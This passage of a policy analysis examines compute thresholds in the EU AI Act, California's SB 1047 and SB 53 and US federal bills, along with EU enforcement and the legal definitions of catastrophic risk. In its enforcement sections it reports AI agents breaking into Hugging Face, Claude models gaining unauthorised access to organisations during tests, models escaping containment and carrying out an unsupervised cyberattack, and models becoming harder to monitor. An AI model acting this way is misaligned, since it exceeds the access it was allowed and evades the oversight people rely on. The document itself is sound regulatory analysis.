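There is less data for 2026, because companies with closed models mostly do not publish training compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speeds assumed earlier, that would buy about 7 × 10^27 operations, about 70 times the American threshold. But the spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much compute went into any one model.

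## How the laws update their own thresholds

Training runs grow and methods improve, so a threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations covers different models each year. Most of the laws and bills name someone who may change the threshold. The European Commission can do so by its own decision, and an under secretary of commerce could do so under the FRONTIER Act. California's officials may only advise the legislature, and under one Senate bill the Energy Secretary could only propose changes.

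### A capability that gets cheaper

Suppose that in 2024 a developer needed 10^26 operations to train a model that could break into a power grid's control systems without help. Suppose also that training efficiency triples every year. The compute needed for the same ability after t years is then 10^26 ÷ 3^t, which halves about every seven and a half months, close to the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated. At the chip speed and the $2 per chip-hour of the earlier examples, and with no change in chip prices:

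| Year | Compute needed | Cost | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $139 million | yes |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million | yes |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million | just |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million | no |

The American threshold stops covering new models with this ability almost at once, and the European threshold stops after a little over two years. By 2027, training such a model takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold in force. DeepSeek used roughly that much to train V3 in 2024, so training runs of this size are not limited to the largest laboratories.

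To track the ability, a threshold would have to fall 27-fold in three years. Even if officials reset it every year, it would be three times too high by the next reset, or nine times too high if they reset it every two years.

| Text | Who decides | Direction | Timetable | What the threshold should track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | Commission | Up or down | "When necessary" | The state of the art |
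| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, with a board's approval | Up or down | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Models with a significant risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 | Legislature, on a department's advice | Up or down | Yearly advice from 1 January 2027 | The frontier of AI development |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, on the Energy Secretary's proposal | Any new definition | None | Not stated |
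| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years | Models that present catastrophic risk |

### Europe's threshold and its exceptions

The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend less essential parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three. Under *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, for reasons that include algorithmic improvements. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty, but it has no deadline, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary.

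The Commission could therefore lower the presumption's threshold to 3 × 10^24 and cover the 2027 model. But the presumption exists to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and by 2027 a model with the abilities of a 2024 leader would be three years behind. Its developer could argue that a threshold low enough to catch it no longer reflects the state of the art, even though the model would be no less able to attack a power grid than the 2024 leader was.

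The Commission can also designate a single model, whatever its size, but this power runs into the same difficulty. Under Article 51 the model must have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most advanced models. "Impact" is the more promising ground for designating a small model, since one that anyone can download might do as much damage as a leading model, but a developer could contest that reading in court.

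The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes the procedure. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The panel had 60 independent experts when the Commission convened it, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. The Commission judges the model by the criteria in the annex, which it can also amend by delegated act. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal. Because the standard is relative, the release of stronger models would probably count as a new reason, so a designation might end soon after the next round of releases.

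Designation also takes staff. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, about two for each member of the unit, not counting the work of finding dangerous models below the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) had already described the Commission as under-resourced for this work.

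### Two Californian mechanisms

SB 1047 gave officials more power to change its thresholds. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the state's Government Operations Agency had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, resetting the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the first deadline, the 10^26 threshold stayed in place until it issued them.

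The agency could not change the $100 million cost test, however, which rose each year with inflation. At the prices used here, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Lowering the compute threshold below that would have had no further effect, because any model newly above the threshold would have cost less than $100 million. The 2027 model costs about $5 million, so the law would not have covered it even if the agency had set the compute threshold at 10^24. The drafters let the agency lower the threshold as smaller models became dangerous, but the cost test limited the effective reduction to about a quarter.

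One of the agency's criteria would have weakened it further. The agency had to consider how much compute developers had used to train *covered* models that seemed likely to cause critical harm. It could have considered evidence about dangerous models below the threshold only under the more general references to scientific literature and technological developments.

An earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing this power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The California Department of Technology must instead recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These recommendations take effect only if the Legislature adopts them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's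 SB 53*.

In the efficiency example, the difference is mainly in timing. If the department recommends a lower threshold in its first report and the Legislature passes it in 2027, the new threshold would apply from 2028, because ordinary California statutes take effect on the following 1 January. By then, the same ability would need only 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

Under the department's instructions, as given in AGORA, the definition of a frontier model should apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a frontier developer should itself be at the frontier. The $5 million model in the example also falls outside that description, because it repeats what leading models could do three years earlier. The department could recommend covering such models because they have become dangerous, a possibility raised in the law's findings, but that would be a different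 kind of law.

The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. All three preferences favour counting operations over testing a model's abilities, which requires a finished model.

### Congress and the one-way power

The US Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like a statute, a joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature.

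Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests that the clause is there because better algorithms could leave risky systems below the threshold. The clause would give Congress a ready-made text to vote on, and the Secretary could propose something other than a compute test. Legally it adds very little, since Congress can amend its own statutes at any time. It also reverses the usual arrangement, under which a major agency rule takes effect unless Congress votes to stop it. In the efficiency example, the 2027 model stays outside the programme until both houses agree to include it.

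The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise its thresholds without Congress, but not lower them. In the bill text on Representative Trahan's website, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. A separate paragraph requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers models that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency.

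Those two paragraphs conflict. Better algorithms make smaller models more dangerous, so an Under Secretary who considered them would often want to lower the threshold, which the first paragraph rules out. For the 2027 model, the Under Secretary could only publish a finding that no increase is warranted and ask Congress to change the law. If the bill became law in early 2027, the first review could come as late as early 2029, when the same ability would need about 4 × 10^23 operations.

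An increase might also be hard to reverse. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and then learned that models trained with 2 × 10^26 could help build weapons, returning to 10^26 would be a decrease. A lawyer might argue that an agency can always repeal its own regulation, but a developer could make a good counterargument from the bill's wording.

### When ordinary models cross the line

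A threshold can also become too low. Clark estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations could cost as little as $7 million. If chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, the same training would cost about $2.6 million three years later, which a medium-sized software company could afford. If leading models used 10^26 operations in 2024 and quadrupled their compute every year, they would use 6.4 × 10^27 by 2027. The software company's model would fall into Europe's top class despite using 1/640 as much compute as the leading models.

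A law meant to follow the frontier would therefore raise its threshold to about 6 × 10^27 by 2027, while one meant to follow the dangerous ability in the first example would lower it to 4 × 10^24. The first threshold is about 1,700 times the second. A single threshold cannot serve both aims, so the instruction on what to track matters more than who revises the number.

France and Germany pushed the Commission to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). A higher threshold would also let the Commission's small staff concentrate on the strongest models. The experts who drafted the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, also wanted a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for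 EU's code* (2025). They also called for regular reviews of the code and for enforcement that gives priority to new, cutting-edge capabilities.

Both groups asked for an increase, not a ban on decreases. Only the FRONTIER Act includes such a ban. The ban makes sense for the revenue and spending thresholds, which inflation erodes. For the compute threshold, the best argument for the ban is probably predictability, because a company below the threshold would know that no official could bring it under the law by lowering it. The ban also leaves any expansion of federal regulation to elected legislators.

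Ordinary models also improve, which weakens the case for raising the threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2027 matches one that needed 2.7 × 10^26 in 2024, which was above even the American threshold. The 2027 model is ordinary only compared with its rivals. Someone who would have regulated a model that capable in 2024 needs a further reason to exempt it in 2027, such as better defences or three years in which similar models did no harm. Such reasons may well exist for some abilities, but the growth in compute is not one of them.

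In Europe, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold can also argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The developer sends its arguments with its notification, and if the Commission finds them insufficient, the model keeps its classification. Under the Commission's guidelines, the arguments must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The software company would presumably submit test scores showing how far its model trails the leading models, and it would have a strong case.

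This exception works for a few models. If dozens of developers can make the same argument, it becomes the normal procedure, and officials spend their time reviewing models that nobody worries about. Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported both a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already has a rebuttal mechanism, so they presumably wanted a quicker or clearer one.

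### Revisions up to December 2026

Nobody with the power to change a compute threshold is known to have used it. Biden's order allowed the Commerce Secretary to change its threshold of 10^26 operations, but the department's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 kept that figure, and Trump revoked the order before the rule was final.

The Commission has come closest to updating its threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states' representatives on an update at the AI Board's September meeting, and it preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. An internal note from early 2026, summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission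 had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not change the threshold, and the Commission's website still listed it as 10^25 on 23 November.

In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended the Act's ability to keep pace with the technology, partly because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That addresses the worry that a model changes after release, but it does not help with a model that never reaches the threshold.

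California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and align its definitions with any federal one, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. No federal statute contains such a definition yet. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's version and left SB 53 in force, the department would be advising the Legislature to follow a threshold that federal officials could raise but not lower.

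## Systemic risk and Europe's late rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI by use and had no compute threshold or chapter on general-purpose models. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, put detailed duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and required chatbots to be identified as machines. The Commission estimated that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

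General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly. Under the 2021 draft, a software company that used a language model rented from a larger developer to build a tool for ranking job applicants would be responsible for the tool's accuracy, data and documentation. The model's developer would only have to cooperate "as appropriate", like any other supplier. But the software company could not inspect the developer's training text or correct a bias inside the model. The Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, each trained for one task, and expected buyers to get the information they needed from their suppliers.

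### The Council's text and Parliament's

Governments noticed the problem before ChatGPT existed. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, proposed to exclude general-purpose systems explicitly. France chaired it next and proposed a new title extending some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Czech presidency kept the French idea in the position the Council adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022, but left the details to a later Commission act. Under that position, a developer could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of use.

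OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to influence the Council's text. By January the service had more than 100 million users. Parliament had moved more slowly and still had time to react. In April 2023 twelve of its members, including the lead negotiators Tudorache and Benifei, published a reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They wrote that AI was advancing faster than they had expected and promised rules for very powerful general-purpose systems.

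The position Parliament adopted on 14 June covered foundation models of every size. It required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. Developers of models that generated text or images also had to disclose that the output was artificial, guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

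Talks between the institutions began the same day, but the negotiators postponed this subject. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 25 September, still lists foundation models among the questions left for later. In October Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, proposed its three tiers: light duties for all foundation models, heavier ones for "very capable" models, and some extra ones for general-purpose systems with very many users.

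### The November breakdown

In November members of Parliament walked out of a meeting because governments had asked to exempt foundation models altogether, IAPP reported. Morrison Foerster attributed the demand to France and Germany, which feared that rules on models would put their developers at a disadvantage. In a joint paper later that month, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the Act regulate uses of AI and leave models to "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish a description of each model under a code of conduct and would face no penalties at first.

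Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, made the fullest case against the chapter. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. In mid-November Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, set out the company's objections on X. He favoured binding rules for products such as medical assistants, but he compared a language model to a programming language, which governments do not ban even though they ban malware written in it. The comparison works for harms that depend on the finished product. It works less well for abilities in the model itself, because a capable enough model might advise a novice on growing a pathogen, which a programming language cannot do.

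Mensch also thought product rules would indirectly put pressure on model developers, since product makers would buy the models that helped them comply. That is plausible for bias in a hiring tool, because the tool's maker is responsible for it. But the maker has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

He called the systemic risks ill-defined and the debate about them philosophical. He argued that the debate assumed exponential progress, while scaling laws predicted diminishing returns. He turned out to be wrong about progress. Scaling laws do show diminishing returns in loss, but practical abilities such as programming kept rising steeply, and developers then found large gains in reinforcement learning, which those laws do not describe.

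Mensch's last objection was that a two-tier law would protect incumbents, because only they could afford the lawyers needed to train a model in the upper tier. At the time of the deal, Mistral's released models were far below the upper tier's final threshold of 10^25 operations, but Epoch AI later estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, had used about 2 × 10^25.

Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg, made a similar argument. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, wanted legislators to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The company had just announced a funding package of more than $500 million with backers from German industry, so the German government, like the French, had a national developer to protect.

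Negotiators met again on 6 December and talked for more than 22 hours before they agreed on general-purpose models. The deal kept binding rules, which the three governments had opposed, but it applied the demanding ones to far fewer models than Parliament had wanted:

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December and final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for firms that build on the model | All models | All models | All models |
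| Summary of training content | Generative models, copyrighted material only | All models | All models |
| Model evaluation | All models | All models | Systemic risk only |
| Risk assessment and reduction | All models | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
| Cybersecurity | All models | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |

In the last week, drafters moved model evaluation to the upper tier and, as the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* shows, added adversarial testing to it, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They also cut the compute threshold tenfold, which brought more models into the tier. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May.

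### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" covers capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition of "systemic risk" builds on it and has three conditions:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
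3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that runs from the model's developer to the seller of the final product.

The draft of 6 December required both reach and foreseeable harm for the second condition, but the adopted text changed "and" to "or". If a model could help design a pathogen but was licensed to only ten research institutes, its developer could have argued under the draft that it had no reach, whereas under the Act foreseeable harm to public health is enough.

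The first condition causes more difficulty because high-impact capabilities change with the frontier. Suppose in one year only the two best models can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. The resulting danger is specific to high-impact capabilities. Two years later, dozens of cheaper models can do the same, and many more people can use them. The danger has grown, but on a strict reading it no longer meets the first condition, because less advanced models now pose it too. Soon after the deal, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raised the related question of whether the definition excludes known risks of smaller models even when they become systemic.

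The Act's recitals make the strict reading less likely, since they list dangers without tying them to one generation of models. The draft recital already listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, disinformation, discrimination, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Courts use recitals to interpret the Act's articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

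Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission uses to designate a model below 10^25 operations. Besides parameters, data and business users, they cover:

- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- special types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- test results, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use;
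- the number of registered end users.

The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets a number for only one of them. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Only the test results and the types of input and output relate directly to danger, while the rest measure a model's size or popularity. The annex mentions biological sequences, but this may not make up for the lack of a separate biological threshold in Europe, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models and a specialised protein model may not qualify as one.

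A developer whose model has systemic risk has four duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

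These duties add to those that apply to every general-purpose model: technical documentation, information for downstream firms, a copyright policy and a training summary. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from part of that documentation but lose the exemption if their model has systemic risk, as Arab48 notes.

### Expectation of stronger models, or worry about downstream firms

Legislators may have added the chapter because they expected much stronger models, or because ChatGPT had made general-purpose models impossible to ignore and the firms building on them would otherwise have borne the whole burden of the Act. These motives would produce different rules. A legislator worried about the software company with the hiring tool would make every model developer hand over information, since the company needs it even when the model is small. A legislator worried about future models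 would require developers of the strongest ones to take measures that do nothing for customers, such as guarding the weights against theft.

The Act contains both kinds of rule, and the worry about downstream firms better explains the general duties. In a Council of the EU note of 28 November 2023, the Spanish presidency said that the Council and Parliament had both wanted to share responsibility more fairly between companies along the value chain. France had proposed its title months before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot explains the urgency of the later talks better than it explains the original idea. The Act also gives downstream firms the right to complain to the Commission about a model developer, and the AI Office opened a channel for this in July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

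Fear of future models is most visible in the upper tier. The November draft based its definition on the idea that a leading model's outputs "may not be known and understood" when its developer releases it. Drafters listed the risk of a model copying itself across computers unaided, which no model could do in 2023. In September 2023 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in her annual speech to Parliament. Mensch, an opponent, also thought the tier rested on a forecast of exponential progress.

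But negotiators also had reasons to create the upper tier that did not depend on forecasts. Parliament had wanted demanding duties for all foundation models, and governments had wanted none. Two tiers let each side claim a partial success, and in December 2023 the upper tier contained mostly or only American models. The structure also had a precedent. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares it to the Digital Services Act of 2022, which gives very large online platforms extra duties to deal with "systemic risks". Negotiators then lowered the threshold to cover models already on sale, and the presidency assured governments that its draft contained "only very limited obligations".

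The forecast therefore explains the content of the upper-tier duties better than why the Act has two tiers. When enforcement began in August 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen said that "Europe anticipated this development", as quoted in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. This is fair for the December 2023 text, but the Commission's own 2021 proposal did not anticipate it.

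### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. The Act left these questions to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while others must show this another way. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

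A company following the safety chapter works through these steps:

1. It writes a framework that sets out levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and the safeguards it will apply at each.
2. For each model, it examines four risks in every case (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation) and looks for others.
3. It tests the model and brings in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.
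4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its own framework. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
6. It secures the weights and reports serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for several other kinds of harm.

The company writes the standard it applies in the fourth step. The AI Office can criticise that standard, but the Code sets no maximum level of risk for all signatories. The Code improves on a company's voluntary policy because a regulator receives the company's reasoning and can ask questions about it.

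OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the Code. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had fought the Act's chapter on general-purpose models in 2023, and within two years they accepted its detailed version. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, including the copyright rules, as harmful to innovation. Its choice suggests that the duties about catastrophic harm were not the most contentious part for every developer.

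Refusing to sign the Code does not remove the Article 55 duties, but it may change what they require. In November 2026 Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outside testers, whom the Code explicitly requires. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, could therefore argue that its own staff may do the testing.

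### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission says that the AI Office used that year for "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A laboratory with a turnover of €10 million risks a fine of up to €15 million, and a company with a turnover of €30 billion risks up to €900 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

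The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary and had not joined the informal talks. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

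By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. However, a recall would achieve little for a model that misbehaves in a laboratory before release, because it is not yet on the market.

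In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office had found them insufficient and then sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). On 6 November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

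Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Any reporting duty has this weakness, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. In November three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

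The AI Office would need more staff to supervise general-purpose models. In June 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for this supervision alone by 2030.

### Models that escape during testing

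Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reproduces a statement in which a Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the rules begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

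On this reading, the duties would start when the model escapes. The Commission could then penalise a company for reporting late or for failing to limit the damage. It would be harder to penalise the company for the weak containment that let the model out, since no duty applied yet.

In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported a different theory. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory would cover the containment itself. Article 55 gives it some support, because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development". But the duty applies only to providers of general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of such a model excludes those still in research before release. A court would have to decide whether "development" covers only the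 earlier stages of models that later go on sale.

The exemption would not help a company whose agents ran on a model it was already selling, so the Commission's question about which models were involved may matter most. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, while a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

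## Catastrophic risk and reportable incidents as legal categories

Most of the American definitions include a death toll and a sum of money, and list the ways a model would have to contribute to the harm. Europe's definition of systemic risk includes neither figure.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm" for an outcome, such as mass deaths, that developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid. SB 53 instead defined "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to such an outcome. Under that definition, a developer can have a catastrophic risk to manage even if no harm occurs.

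### How much harm counts

| Text | Deaths and serious injuries | Property damage | Events counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series |
| RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Not specified |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
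| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, ignoring falls in share value | A single incident |

New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois Act use the same numbers as California's statute.

The casualty threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fell by half while the bill was before the Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, puts it at more than 100 people, and a later California Assembly analysis puts it at more than 50. A chemical release that seriously injured 70 people would meet only the later threshold.

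Other edits that summer narrowed the definition. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent defrauds 200,000 people of $6,000 each over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. The July draft would have counted this as one scheme, but under the enacted text a court might well treat it as 200,000 separate incidents, each far below $1 billion.

### The listed routes

| Route | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | FRONTIER Act |
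|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level help with such a weapon | Same as July | Help that is not publicly available, with cyber weapons added |
| Cyberattack | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Conducting or assisting one | Only by a model without meaningful human oversight | Same as SB 53 |
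| Other crime | With limited human oversight | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight | Same as SB 53 |
| Evading control | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Anything else | Harms of comparable severity | None | None | None |

The cyberattack row matters most in practice. Suppose a model writes malware for a criminal group, and the group chooses a power grid as its target and blacks out a region, killing 120 hospital patients. SB 1047 would have covered this because the model supplied instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53's July draft would have covered it as assistance. The FRONTIER Act, in the bill text on Representative Trahan's website, would cover it if the malware is a cyber weapon and the help was not publicly available. The enacted SB 53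 doesn't cover it. Its weapons provision leaves out cyber weapons, and its other provisions don't apply because people supervised the attack and the model never evaded anyone's control. Legislators may have wanted to keep ordinary programming help out of the definition, but the change from the July draft also removed cyberattacks that people direct, which are the most familiar kind.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion applies if a chatbot repeats a synthesis from a published textbook, but probably not if it combines steps from forty papers, corrects the errors and adapts the result to the attacker's equipment, because nobody has published the instructions in that form. A developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer,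 since that chatbot also runs on a foundation model. SB 1047 was looser because it ruled out only covered models as public sources, so the output of a model below its thresholds could have counted.

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

### Lists written before the events

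Several of these routes had no precedent when the drafters wrote them. By September 2025 nobody had publicly traced a mass-casualty weapon or a killing to a model acting alone, or shown that a model had escaped its developer and harmed outsiders. The closest case came to light in November 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, when Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. But people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the campaign probably fell outside the route that requires a model to act without supervision.

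In SB 53's findings, the Legislature wrote only of "concern" about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Eight of California's members of Congress had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, telling Newsom that its concerns were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the bill passed.

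The lists were therefore forecasts, and they predicted the kind of event well but its scale less well. Ten months after Newsom signed the law, a model that had evaded its developer's control carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. The drafters had tied such events to disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but this first real case caused no known injuries and far less damage.

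### What a developer must report

A critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report to the authorities. SB 53 lists four kinds. New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

| | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | FRONTIER Act |
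|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights | Any | Only with death or bodily injury | Any |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | With death, injury or damage to money or property | Only with death or bodily injury | Any |
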